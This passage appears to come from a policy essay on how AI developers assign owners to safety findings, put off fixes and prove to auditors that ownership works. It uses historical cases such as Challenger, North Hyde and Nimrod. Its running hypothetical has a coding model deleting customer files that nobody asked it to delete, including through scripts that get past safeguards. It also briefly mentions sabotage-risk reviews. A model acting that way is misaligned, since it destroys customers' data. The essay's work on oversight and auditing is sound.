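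In the example, Howard's team plans to train the next coding model partly on records of tasks that the current one completed. If 0.4 percent of a million records include a deletion that nobody asked for, the new model will be trained on 4,000 examples of the fault, all from tasks that apparently went well. Howard has to remove those records before training starts, so he needs the finding before then.

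Retiring the old model should not close the entry by itself. Some customers may still be using it, and its replacement may have the same fault.

### An owner who leaves

If Marta resigns in the third week, the hazards she owns should pass to Joan on Marta's last day, and Joan should have two working days to choose a new owner for the serious ones. The same rule should apply when an owner changes jobs within the company, goes on long leave or loses control of the relevant budget.

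The simplest way to keep the owner of a finding up to date is to connect the register of findings to the staff directory, so that nobody has to remember to update it. Each entry should include both the owner's name and job title, since the owner may leave and the team the title refers to may be disbanded.

A good handover also includes a conversation, because people often leave useful details out of a register. Marta may know that one large customer turned the safeguard off, or that Howard's six weeks was an optimistic guess.

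### A fault in a supplier's or customer's system

An AI developer can assign someone to limit the harm on its own side from a fault in a supplier's software, even though it cannot order the supplier to fix it. That person can report the fault, restrict the software's use or stop using it. After reporting the flaw in Artifactory, OpenAI still had to decide whether to restart its tests.

Customers can recreate a hazard that the developer has fixed. Suppose an accounting firm builds a tool on the coding model and turns off Marta's confirmation step because the tool runs long tasks overnight, when nobody is there to answer. The firm is responsible for its tool, but Marta still owns the question of whether the developer should let customers turn the step off.

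She should not assume that the firm understands the risk. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people who build software on other organizations' models and surveyed 86 more for *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. Most knew about AI safety concerns but often did too little about them when preparing a project and choosing a model. They also complained of poor documentation. Of those surveyed, 47 percent had only one or two years' experience with deep learning, the technique behind these models.

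Marta's notice to customers should therefore give the deletion rate, the conditions that cause deletions, a test they can run and the safeguard they should leave on. It should also ask each firm to name the person who will deal with it. A notice sent to a general mailbox could easily fail to get the problem fixed, as happened with Equifax's email about its software flaw. If a firm does not reply and its tool is still deleting files, Marta can make the confirmation step compulsory.

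### More findings than people

Assigning findings to owners doesn't help if each owner has a hundred of them. A developer can work out how many owners it needs with a simple formula from the study of queues: the average number of open findings equals the number that arrive each week multiplied by the average number of weeks each stays open. If 40 arrive a week, about the rate at the typical nuclear plant that Carroll described, and each takes six weeks to close, an average of 240 will be open at any time. With a limit of ten per owner, the developer needs 24 owners.

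The limit of ten is a guess, and one difficult hazard can take more work than twenty easy ones. A limit is still useful because it makes a shortage visible. When Marta has ten open findings, the eleventh goes to Joan, who can give Marta more staff, find another owner or accept one of the risks for a stated time. Without a limit, Marta would quietly decide which hazards to neglect, and Joan might not notice because every hazard would still have an owner's name beside it.

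A developer can also reduce the number of findings before it hires anyone. Duke and colleagues at different desks may have recorded the same fault several times,

 for instance if Duke tests another product and has never seen Ruth's entry. Colin can merge those copies when they arrive. The 31 support tickets about missing files need one owner, not 31.

Marta should rank the remaining work by severity. She should deal with 200 deletions a day before a fault that adds a stray comma to the model's code, even if the comma appears in every task and generates more complaints. For the least serious findings, she can decide in a minute to live with the fault until a set date, which lets the finder know that somebody has read the report.

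If a developer has too few people to handle even the serious findings, the shortage is itself a hazard, and the developer should assign it to the executive who sets staffing and launch dates. That executive can hire, move engineers from new features to repairs, or launch fewer products until the number of open findings falls.

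## How can a fix be put off without being forgotten?

An AI developer can put off a fix without forgetting it if the delay has an end date and something happens automatically when that date passes. For example, an airliner with certain broken parts can fly for a fixed number of days, then has to stay on the ground until mechanics repair them. NASA and the company that owns the high-voltage grid in England and Wales also had written rules for known problems, but those rules always let someone approve one more flight or another year of service.

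### The constraint that NASA kept waiving

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets, the second as a backup for the first. In June 1985 Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, inspected a booster that had flown in April. In its nozzle joint, the first ring had never sealed, and hot gas had begun to erode the second.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded by placing a launch constraint on all later flights, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. A constraint was supposed to apply until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight.

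Mulloy then waived the constraint for every flight. Of the six shuttle flights between then and Challenger's last launch, five came back with new signs of heat or erosion on the O-rings. He told the commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest damage at the review before each launch and checking that it was within past experience. That test gets easier to pass as the damage gets worse, because each damaged flight is added to the experience that later damage is compared with.

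Marshall had a technical argument for continuing to fly. Its engineers thought the first ring had failed because a leak test at low pressure had missed a bad seal, so they raised the test pressure. But NASA and Thiokol knew that higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. The interim safeguard probably made one part of the hazard worse. Nozzle joints showed damage on 12 percent of flights before an earlier pressure increase, 56 percent after it, and 88 percent after this one.

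The Presidential Commission noted that the manager who imposed the constraint also regularly waived it. NASA's rules required him to report the constraint to the next level of management, but officials there apparently did not know it existed.

The constraint then disappeared from the records. According to Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, Marshall's director of engineering wanted in December 1985 to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Russell wrote a memo giving 17 reasons to close the O-ring problem, although his own team was still looking for a solution. He told the commission he wrote it "because I was asked to do it."

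On 23 January 1986, staff at Marshall marked the problem as closed. Mulloy said this was a mistake, because he had rejected the request. But because the entry was closed, nobody raised the constraint as an open item at the review for Challenger, which launched on 28 January and broke apart.

The constraint covered the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed was between two sections of the booster, and Marshall had never placed a constraint on those joints. Even so, a constraint that nobody could waive until the problem was fixed would have kept the shuttle on the ground. Closing the constraint probably mattered less than waiving it, since Mulloy would very likely have granted a seventh waiver if it had stayed open.

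The permanent fix also lacked the resources it needed. In October 1985 a Thiokol manager began a report with "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the work. A deferral is much more likely to end on time if someone has already reserved the people and money for the repair.

### The moisture reading at North Hyde

On the night of 20 March 2025 a transformer caught fire at North Hyde, an electricity substation in west London. The fire cut off 71,655 homes and businesses, and Heathrow Airport closed. NESO, the public body that runs Britain's electricity system, traces the fire to a bushing in its *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025). A bushing is an insulated connection that carries high-voltage current into the transformer, and moisture had most likely got into this one and caused a short circuit.

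National Grid, which owned the transformer, had taken an oil sample from that bushing in July 2018. The moisture was at the highest level in the company's guidance, which said this meant an imminent fault. Staff should have kept the transformer out of service until they had replaced the bushing or taken other precautions, but they recorded the reading and did none of this.

There is no sign that anyone decided to put off replacing the bushing. The company did repeatedly put off the transformer's basic maintenance:

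| Planned date | Why the work did not happen |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | National Grid gave priority to higher-risk work |
| October 2022 | A neighbouring transformer developed a problem |
| September 2024 | A defect at another substation meant North Hyde had to stay on |
| May 2025 | National Grid moved it to November 2025 to make better use of its resources |

Each reason is sensible by itself. In 2023 the company also lengthened the gap between basic services from four years to five, which moved the transformer's deadline back by a year. Basic maintenance did not include sampling oil from the bushings, so an earlier service might also have missed the moisture. But NESO thought staff could have used the shutdown to take a sample.

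From December 2022, as an interim safeguard, National Grid staff checked the transformer every three months for unusual heat and radio interference. These checks could not detect moisture, though they might have detected damage caused by it. Staff found nothing in December 2024, and the next check was due three days after the fire.

National Grid had left another repair undone. A 2022 review found that the fire suppression system for this transformer and its neighbour did not work, and it was still broken in March 2025. NESO could not establish whether a working system would have helped, and National Grid said an explosive failure would probably have overwhelmed it. But National Grid had no process for considering the overdue maintenance and the broken fire protection together.

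Ofgem (2025), the energy regulator, opened an investigation in July 2025 and noted that the cause was a preventable fault. It also had National Grid commission an independent audit. *DNV Independent Asset Audit* (Cliteur, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) was generally reassuring. National Grid had deferred 10.8 percent of its required maintenance and inspection work, within its own limit of 15 percent.

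That limit is a weak control because it applies to the number of jobs deferred, regardless of how dangerous they are. A company can defer 10 percent of its work, including its most dangerous job. Routine work is also the easiest to count. Repairs that followed from an inspection had no due dates, so Cliteur and colleagues could not tell whether they were late. They added that this was not unusual in the industry. Staff had taken only 72.8 percent of bushing oil samples on time, partly because sampling requires switching off the transformer.

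In March 2026 Ofgem's *Independent Asset Audit on critical National Grid Electricity Transmission (NGET) substation assets* (2026) asked the company to review how it escalates deferred maintenance and to start measuring whether deferred jobs get done. In its reply, National Grid (2026) promised a plan with accountable owners and interim milestones.

### Repair deadlines for airliners

Few airliners would leave on time if every part had to work before every flight, so each airline has a minimum equipment list, which sets out what may be broken when an aircraft takes off, for how long, and under what conditions. The FAA publishes a master list for most aircraft types. NATA (2024), an aviation trade association, explains that an airline's own list cannot be less restrictive than the master list.

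Most items fall into one of four categories:

| Category | Time allowed for the repair | Can the airline extend it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item | No |
| B | 3 days | Once |
| C | 10 days | Once |
| D | 120 days | No |

Veryon, which sells aircraft maintenance software, describes the limit on extensions in its *Mastering MELs Webinar Series Resources and Q and A*. The aircraft cannot legally fly after the deadline, so nobody has to argue for grounding it. At Marshall, by contrast, anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to persuade managers who wanted to continue.

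Conditions for flying with the fault also have to be clear enough to check, such as "daytime flights only" rather than "take extra care." FAA's *AC 120-125* (2023) calls for specific conditions.

A separate FAA rule, *N 8900.223*, lets an airline extend a scheduled maintenance interval by at most 10 percent, and never by more than 500 flying hours. The airline needs a technical justification. It cannot use extensions to suit flight schedules or make up for poor planning, or so often that the longer interval becomes normal. Two of National Grid's reasons for delay, in 2021 and 2025, concerned priorities and resources, so they would probably not have justified an extension under this rule.

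Automatic deadlines work best when equipment can be shut down safely, so the comparison with airlines is a little unfair to National Grid. An airline can ground one aircraft and use another, but switching off a transformer can leave a city short of power, which is why North Hyde had to stay on in September 2024.

The airline system also has gaps. Most private flights in the US are exempt from the deadlines for categories B, C and D. The aviation writer Albright describes arguing with mechanics who think such repairs can wait until the next regular inspection, and says whether they can depends on the operator's authorization and how its list is written.

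The FAA has also had trouble ending its own temporary measures. Its *N 8900.625* describes how people had misapplied the rules for equipment added to an aircraft after its original design. In April 2018 the agency issued an interim policy while it dealt with the problem, then extended it until November 2019.

### Federal computers and chemical plants

US federal agencies record known security weaknesses in a plan of action and milestones. Each entry lists the weakness, who is responsible for it, the resources needed and a date for each step. A senior official decides whether the system can keep running in the meantime and, if so, accepts the risk. The White House budget office's 2001 instructions require an agency that misses the first completion date to keep that date in the plan and record the new one separately, so that a reader can see, for example, that a repair due in March has slipped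 three times.

The drawback is that the system usually keeps running after the date passes. Federal inspectors general have often found repairs that were long overdue.

US process safety rules require employers at plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to resolve each recommendation from a team's hazard study, document how, and write a schedule for the work. An employer can reject a recommendation, but government inspectors expect written evidence that, for example, the study contains a factual error or another measure would protect workers equally well.

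This rule is meant to keep plans from lapsing without anyone rejecting them, as General Motors' 2005 plan for its ignition keys did. But it requires employers only to act in a "timely" way and sets no deadline, so a plant can still keep postponing the fix.

### What a deferral should contain

An AI developer can combine the best parts of these systems. A sound deferral includes a record of the risk and who accepted it, an interim safeguard, an expiry date, and a list of events that would end it early. Each renewal needs approval from someone more senior than the last approver.

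The worse the possible harm, the more senior the first approver should be and the shorter the deferral. These limits are a proposal:

| Worst realistic harm | Who can accept the risk | Longest first deferral |
|---|---|---|
| An annoyance that users can easily undo | The owner | 180 days |
| A loss that a customer cannot undo | The vice president above the owner | 90 days |
| Deaths, serious injuries or a major security breach | The chief executive, who informs the board | 14 days |

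In the file-deletion example, Marta, who owns the hazard, decides to add the confirmation step immediately. Howard wants to put off retraining the model from six weeks to 90 days, because his team is fixing a worse fault that exposes customers' passwords.

Neither the confirmation step nor the recoverable folder catches files that the model deletes through a script it has written. Suppose that further tests show that scripts account for one deletion in ten. Of the estimated 200 deletions a day, about 20 would then get past both safeguards, with a plausible range of 9 to 39. The entry would look like this:

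| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Work put off | Retraining, from six weeks to 90 days |
| Risk | About 20 deletions a day that customers cannot undo, or 1,800 over 90 days |
| Accepted by | Joan, the vice president |
| Interim safeguards | Confirmation step and recoverable folder; Neil, the verifier, tests both every week |
| Ends early if | Such deletions pass 40 a day, a safeguard stops working, or the product gains access to companies' shared drives |
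| If day 90 passes without retraining | The model loses permission to run scripts that can delete files |
| Renewal | Only by the executive above Joan |

Marta cannot approve this deferral, because customers would permanently lose files. She also wants to keep the product on sale, much as Mulloy wanted to keep the shuttle flying.

The loss of permission on day 90 is the most important term. It makes the product less useful, which gives Marta and Howard a reason to finish on time. If they finish late, the lost permission still makes customers safer. The engineers should build and test this restriction at the start, since nobody will want to spend time on it in the last week.

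Neil's weekly test should include a deletion by script to check how much the safeguards miss. North Hyde's quarterly checks took place on schedule, but they were meant to find something else.

The early-ending events cover changes whose timing nobody can predict. Forty deletions a day would be just above the plausible range, so it would suggest Joan had accepted a larger risk than she thought. Access to shared drives would let the model delete other people's files as well as the user's own. OpenAI already writes down which foreseeable changes would undermine its reasons for releasing a model, and it could do the same for each mitigation it puts off.

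Renewing a deferral needs a more senior approver because one more month always looks acceptable. In this case, another month would mean about 600 more deleted customer files, while retraining would take engineers weeks. The approver should see the total number of deletions since the first day, which would reach 7,300 after a year, and the original completion date.

A developer that uses safety cases should update them when it defers a mitigation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize AI researchers for focusing on whether a model is safe to release. In industries such as aerospace, engineers maintain the safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. If the safety case for the coding model assumes that retraining will take six weeks, it becomes wrong on the day Joan agrees to 90.

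They also warn of "paper safety", in which people fill in safety documents to confirm a decision they have already made. Senior approvers could easily do this with renewals, particularly if they see dozens a month. Requiring new test results for each renewal would help a little, but the automatic restriction protects better because it works even when an approver forgets to read the form.

Strict terms can also lead people to close an item early, as the pressure to clear old problems did at Marshall. Managers should avoid setting targets for the number of old items, or at least exclude items with a valid deferral from those targets.

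### Small risks add up

A developer can have good reason to accept each of several risks and still end up with too much risk in total. Suppose a developer has accepted 20 independent risks, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a serious incident in a year. The chance of at least one incident that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. If the developer keeps all 20 risks for five years, the chance of at least one incident rises to 63 percent.

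Together, those twenty risks carry an 18 percent chance of an incident, and nobody who approved just one of them agreed to that. Someone therefore has to keep a running total of the combined risk, and Joan should see it before she accepts the twenty-first.

The calculation changes if the risks are related. The 20 safeguards might all depend on the same monitoring system, for instance, and fail together when it does:

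| How the 20 risks are related | Chance of at least one incident | Chance of all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18% | Practically zero |
| Half of each risk comes from one shared cause | 10% | 0.5% |
| All of the risk comes from one shared cause | 1% | 1% |

The average number of incidents is 0.2 a year in every row. A shared cause makes a year with no incidents more likely, but also makes a disastrous year much more likely. A developer that looked only at the chance of at least one incident would wrongly conclude that relying on a single monitoring system had made it safer.

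A team can also make the same mistake in every estimate. If it is too optimistic and each risk is really 3 percent, the chance of at least one incident is 46 percent, even if the risks are independent.

The chance of at least one incident is no higher than the sum of the percentages, here 20 percent, provided that each estimate takes the other deferrals into account. Often the estimates don't, because people assess each deferral as if everything else were working.

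Imagine a transformer with a 1 percent chance of catching fire in a year and a suppression system that stops nine fires in ten. These are invented figures, but they show the problem:

| What the company has put off | Chance of an uncontrolled fire in a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% |
| Maintenance, which doubles the chance of a fire | 0.2% |
| Repairing the suppression system | 1% |
| Both | 2% |

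The two deferrals add 0.1 and 0.9 percentage points separately. Together they add 1.9 points, more than the sum of the two, because the suppression system is broken just when a fire has become more likely.

Airlines partly deal with this through their equipment lists. Veryon gives the example of a broken fire detector on an aircraft's auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine. An airline that defers repairing the detector must follow the restrictions that apply when the power unit itself is out of order. Similarly, an AI developer should list the safeguards that each deferral relies on. If the recoverable folder breaks, Joan can then use the register to find every deferral that depends on it.

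The developer should keep separate totals for different levels of harm, since a 1 percent chance of losing some files is not comparable to a 1 percent chance of a death. The totals will be rough because many AI risks have no reliable failure rate. For those, it is still useful to count how many deferrals affect the same product or rely on the same safeguard.

### When putting off a fix is right

Cliteur and colleagues think putting off some fixes is generally reasonable and sometimes unavoidable. Howard's deferral makes sense because his engineers can fix only one fault at a time, and exposed passwords could do more harm than the remaining deletions. National Grid's 2021 decision to do higher-risk work first might have been right for the same reason, if the people making it had known about the moisture reading.

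Deferring a fix can also be safer than rushing it. Retraining a model can change behaviour unrelated to the fault, so a version released without proper testing might replace a known problem with an unknown one. Waiting can also make sense if the company will withdraw the product in a month and customers have a safeguard until then.

The case for waiting is much weaker when nobody can estimate the risk, because the approver does not know what they are accepting. If the possible harm is minor, a short deferral to measure the risk is reasonable. If the possible harm is severe and no safeguard addresses it, the developer should switch off the feature or stop the test until one does. This may occasionally mean losing weeks of work to a false alarm.

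## What evidence would convince an auditor that ownership works?

An auditor needs to see that owners make decisions and that those decisions change what happens. A complete set of signed documents cannot show this. The Royal Air Force had such a set for its Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and all 14 people on board died.

### The Nimrod safety case

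Fuel had escaped, most likely during air-to-air refuelling, and touched a very hot pipe. The pipe dated from about 1969, and two later modifications had added to the danger. Between 2001 and 2005, three organizations drew up a safety case that should have caught this danger. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

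The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry. His October 2009 report, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, states that BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". These shares probably overlap, since the fire hazard, H73, was apparently both.

Managers at BAE Systems knew about the gaps, but at handover meetings in 2004 the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left in this state. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports the inquiry's finding that the man who led the work at BAE Systems was not open about them. BAE Systems misled the project team and QinetiQ, but both could probably have found out by reading its reports. The project team did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and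 the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the signing took place during a PowerPoint session.

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologized and accepted full responsibility for failing to apply its own procedures properly.

The project team later reviewed the outstanding hazards and classed H73 as "tolerable". A reader of the list would then have seen a decision about H73, but the decision was badly mistaken. Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave (2013) writes in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that it was also hard to work out who was responsible for what, and that the ministry had a great many safety committees.

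An auditor who visited in 2005 and checked only that the Nimrod had a safety case, signatures and a classification for H73 would have passed the aircraft. To find the problem, the auditor would have had to ask what kept the fuel away from the pipe in H73, or what would put out a fire there. That part of the aircraft had no fire suppression system. Engineers at the Nimrod's home base might have pointed this out, but very few of them knew that the safety case existed.

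Haddon-Cave complained that audits of safety cases tended to examine the process and ignore the substance. He quoted a former railway inspector who had told an earlier inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground.

### A rule that exists and a rule that operates

A rule that somebody with authority has written down is operating only if people follow it even when it is inconvenient. The FAA had a rule requiring a yearly review of helicopter routes, but nobody could produce a record of a review.

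Financial auditors make the same distinction. They first ask whether a control would work if people followed it, and then whether people followed it over several months, since staff can easily follow a rule on the day of the audit.

Most of the evidence a company can hand over answers only the first of those questions. *The Investigation of Safety Management Systems and Safety Culture* (French and Steel, 2017) describes what British rail accident investigators can learn from each kind of evidence. Formal documents may reveal a risk that the rules do not cover, but they do not show that anyone follows the rules. Maintenance records are better evidence of what people do, but they are often incomplete or inaccurate, and an entry saying that someone did a job does not prove it. Earlier audit reports can also mislead, because the audits may have been part of the problem.

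Surveys of staff attitudes are not a safe substitute for other evidence that ownership works. French and Steel cite a study of offshore workers in which a questionnaire given before an accident missed safety problems that emerged afterwards.

### Seven tests

Suppose that Irene audits the developer whose coding model deleted files. She needs the register, access to the systems behind it and the right to choose her own samples. She could run seven tests in this order:

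| Test | What passes | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace findings into the register | Each has an entry, or a recorded reason for leaving it out | Staff discussed a danger and nobody recorded it |
| 2. Trace entries back to real work | Code, test runs or spending match the entry | The only evidence is a status such as "in progress" |
| 3. Match owners against current staff | Every owner still has the job and can order the fix | An owner has left, changed jobs or lost the budget |
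| 4. Ask owners, without warning, what they last decided | The owner can describe the decision and what comes next | The owner thinks the hazard belongs to someone else |
| 5. Retest closed items | The fault is gone, or no worse than the level accepted | The fault is still there or has come back |
| 6. Look for a launch that an owner delayed or changed | An owner's objection led to a delay, a smaller launch or a new safeguard | Launches ignored owners' objections and nobody accepted the risk |
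| 7. Enter a test finding and time its path | It reaches the right owner and gets a decision on time | It stops moving and nobody notices |

Irene starts outside the register because she can't use it to find what people left out. She takes 60 random findings from test reports, incident logs, support tickets and staff chats, then looks for each one in the register. The chats take longest because people rarely call something a finding there. They write "is this expected?" or "has anyone seen this before?", so she can search for phrases like these. The OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board in May 2026 may well have left similar messages.

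If nine of the 60 have no entry, the register is probably missing about 15 percent of findings. A developer that records 12 findings a week would then fail to record about two more each week, or 110 a year. Irene should not count trivial faults that belong in a team's own bug tracker, and she may need an engineer from another team to identify them.

For the second test she works in the other direction, from the entries to the work they describe. According to one entry, Howard's team is retraining the model, so she looks for the training run and the computing time it used. According to another, Marta has added a confirmation step, so Irene can ask the model to delete a file and see whether it asks for confirmation. A computing bill is better evidence than a status update because nobody wrote it to satisfy an auditor. General Motors' 2005 plan for its ignition keys would have failed this test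 within months.

A program can check every hazard's owner against the staff directory overnight, so the auditor doesn't need to sample. Checking whether owners have the power to fix their hazards takes longer. If a fix needs 12 weeks of engineers' time and the owner controls only 8, the auditor should find out whether the owner has asked for the other 4 and what answer they got.

Irene then telephones owners without notice, so they can't read their entries the night before, and asks what they last decided about a particular hazard. They may look up the numbers. She wants to know whether they realize that the decision is theirs. She should call them one at a time, because French and Steel warn that social pressure can affect what people say in groups. They also say that senior managers represent their company's interests when they answer questions, so Irene should check Marta's answers with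 people who work for Marta. She can also ask Ruth, who found the deletions, whether anyone told her what happened to her report.

Retesting closed items is the most work because Irene, like Neil, has to design her own tests and run them many times. Designing tests for 60 faults could take months, so she might retest only 15. She should test the version customers use now, because a later update can bring an old fault back.

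The launch test checks whether owners have real power by looking for a launch that an owner delayed or changed. Irene asks for messages written before the launch, since a manager could later describe an ordinary delay as a safety decision. If she finds no such launch, perhaps no owner had a good reason to object. But if the developer launched 12 products in a year, most of them with serious findings open, and no owner changed anything, the owners probably had little influence. Ownership can still work when an owner is overruled, as long as someone with authority recorded that they accepted the risk.

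Finally, Irene enters a finding through the ordinary route and records how long it takes to get a default owner, a lasting owner and a decision. She should use a real but minor fault she has found herself, because staff would resent spending a week on an invented one. Ideally, it should be a fault that neither of two teams is clearly responsible for. She should also enter one finding on a Friday evening, because the process may work well only when the person who runs it is at their desk.

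### What a clean sample proves

If an auditor checks 60 records at random and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 5 percent. If 5 percent of all records were bad, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. The auditor can therefore rule out a failure rate much above 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not a rate of 3 or 4 percent.

Smaller samples prove much less:

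| Records checked, with no failures | Failure rate that is still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Five test findings that all reach the right owner are therefore encouraging but weak evidence, as are 15 closed items that all pass a retest. If Irene finds one failure among her 60 records, the true failure rate could be as high as 8 percent. If she finds three, it could be as high as 12 percent.

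The calculation assumes a large register. If the register has only 120 open entries and Irene checks 60 and finds them all good, she can rule out five or more bad ones among the 120. The calculation also assumes that she draws the records at random. If the developer chose them, she would learn only that the developer has 60 good records.

Random samples are a poor way to check the most dangerous hazards. If 20 of the 1,000 entries in a register could lead to deaths, a random sample of 60 has a 29 percent chance of missing all of them. The auditor should check all 20 and sample the rest.

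### Is the backlog growing?

If 12 new findings arrive each week and each stays open for ten weeks on average, about 120 will be open at any time. Irene can use this to check the developer's own figures. If the developer reports those two numbers but the register shows only 60 open findings, either one of the figures is wrong or people are removing entries without closing them properly.

If staff close only ten findings a week, the backlog grows by two a week. After a year, the 120 open findings have become 224, and a new finding waits about 22 weeks if staff deal with them in order.

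The average time to close a finding can look excellent while the hardest findings stay open. Suppose twelve findings arrive each week, and staff close the ten easiest within a week but never reach the two hardest. The developer could truthfully report an average of a week or less, because the average only includes closed findings. After a year, more than 100 of the hardest findings would still be open. Irene should therefore ask how old the open findings are, especially the serious ones.

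A backlog can grow for a good reason, such as a better test that produces a burst of findings. Nuclear plants that began to take reporting seriously saw a similar burst. Irene should worry more if the backlog has grown for three quarters in a row and no executive has hired people, cut the number of launches or accepted some of the risks.

### How people can game the measures

Staff can improve almost any of these numbers without making anything safer, so each one needs a second measure beside it:

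| Measure | How to improve it without reducing the risk | Second measure that exposes this |
|---|---|---|
| Number of serious findings open | Downgrade them | Independent regrading of downgraded findings |
| Average time to close | Close them early | Failed retests and reopened entries |
| Number of new findings | Stop writing them down | Findings in chats, logs and tickets with no entry |
| Share with a named owner | Give hundreds to one executive | Findings per owner, and each owner's last decision |
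| Share decided on time | Move the due date | The original due date |
| Speed of test findings | Learn to recognize them | Speed of real findings of similar severity |

Downgrading is the hardest of these to judge because it is often right, as when further tests show that a fault is rarer than it seemed. Irene could take 40 findings that staff downgraded last quarter and 40 that they left alone, hide the grades, and ask two engineers from another team to grade all 80. The engineers will disagree with some grades in both groups, but if they give a higher grade to 15 of the downgraded findings and only four of the others, staff have probably been downgrading too freely. Irene should then check whether the downgrades came just before a launch or a deadline.

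A number can be misleading even when nobody is cheating. General Motors' engineers sincerely thought of stalling as a matter of convenience, so they counted fewer safety problems.

If the average time to close an entry falls from ten weeks to six while failed retests rise from two in 40 to 12 in 40, much of the extra speed probably comes from staff closing entries too early. Staff could hide this by recording a returning fault as a new finding instead of reopening the old entry. Irene can catch some of those cases by searching new entries for descriptions that match closed ones.

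Findings that nobody writes down are probably the most harmful, because they make every other number look better, including backlogs and the share of deadlines met. If the number of new findings falls by half but customers complain as much as before, Irene should spend more of her time on chats and support tickets.

An auditor could vary her measures between audits so that staff cannot prepare for a fixed list. This would make it harder for the developer to compare one year with another, so it makes sense to keep a few measures constant.

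### What outsiders can see now

People outside an AI company can usually see only whether a rule exists. They can read the company's safety framework, its reports on new models and whatever it publishes after an incident, but they cannot see the register or find out whether there is one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside assessments of the most capable AI systems as of December 2025. Most assessors had the same access as ordinary users. They mainly tested models and paid comparatively little attention to how companies manage risk. The assessments were one-off and voluntary, under private contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. A few went deeper, such as METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

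Outsiders can still run a weak version of Irene's last test by reporting a real fault to a company and timing its response. A quick, specific answer would suggest that somebody owns the problem, but silence would prove little because the company might fix the fault without replying.

### What confidentiality and legal privilege block

AI companies have good reasons to keep parts of a register private. An entry may describe an unfixed security hole, include a customer's data or identify an employee who reported a colleague. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Software could also summarize material that is too sensitive to share directly.

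Confidentiality is a weaker objection to an audit of ownership than to an audit of the models. To find out whether Marta made a decision on time, Irene needs names, dates and the decision. She seldom needs the details of an attack or any part of the model. The main exception is when she retests closed items.

Legal privilege can be a greater obstacle. In the United States, a company can refuse to disclose confidential communications with its lawyers if their purpose was legal advice. Under the Supreme Court's 1981 decision in *Upjohn Co. v. United States*, the privilege covers what an engineer told the lawyer about a fault, but not the fault itself. The facts may still be hard to get if the only good account of them is in a lawyer's memo. Even an honest company may refuse to show such a memo to an outside auditor, because doing so risks losing the privilege, and people suing the company could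 then demand to see it.

Developers can reduce the problem by keeping legal advice out of the register. An entry can record that the model deletes files in 0.4 percent of long tasks and that Marta must decide by Wednesday, while the lawyers' view of the company's liability goes in a separate file.

Irene should report how many of the records in her sample she could not see. Suppose the company withholds six of the 60 and the other 54 are good. If she leaves out the six, the failure rate could be as high as about 5 percent. If all six were failures, it could be as high as 19 percent. She does not have to assume the worst, but readers should know how much her result depends on records that only the company has seen.

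### What the Illinois audits could check

Illinois will require independent audits from January 2028, while California and New York have no similar requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but they can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

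The Act's most useful provision for ownership requires auditors to assess a developer's internal controls in detail, including how the developer designates and empowers the senior staff responsible. An auditor could compare those people's authority with the cost of the fixes they are responsible for, and look for a launch that one of them changed. But the Act does not define internal controls, so another auditor could read an organization chart, interview two executives and consider the assessment complete.

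The audits will also miss many known model issues, such as deleted customer files, because they cover only the Act's section on safety frameworks, which concerns catastrophic risks. Like California's law, the Act requires an anonymous channel for employees' reports, with regular updates to the employee and to officers and directors. An auditor could use these reports and updates to trace a warning from the employee to the directors, but they fall under a different section, so the mandatory audit doesn't have to include them.

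Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, and readers should probably read that part first. If the auditor read policies and interviewed managers but never drew a sample of findings, a favourable conclusion is weak evidence that ownership works. Outsiders cannot check the work, because the auditor's working papers are exempt from freedom of information requests even if the state obtains them.

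Developers cannot make an auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. There are few large AI developers, so their auditors could easily come to depend on a few clients too.

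### What recent proposals ask for

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. Auditors would see governance records and interview staff. The unintended behaviours they consider worth auditing include an AI system permanently deleting critical files, so the case of the coding model would fit the scope of their audits better than the scope of the Illinois law.

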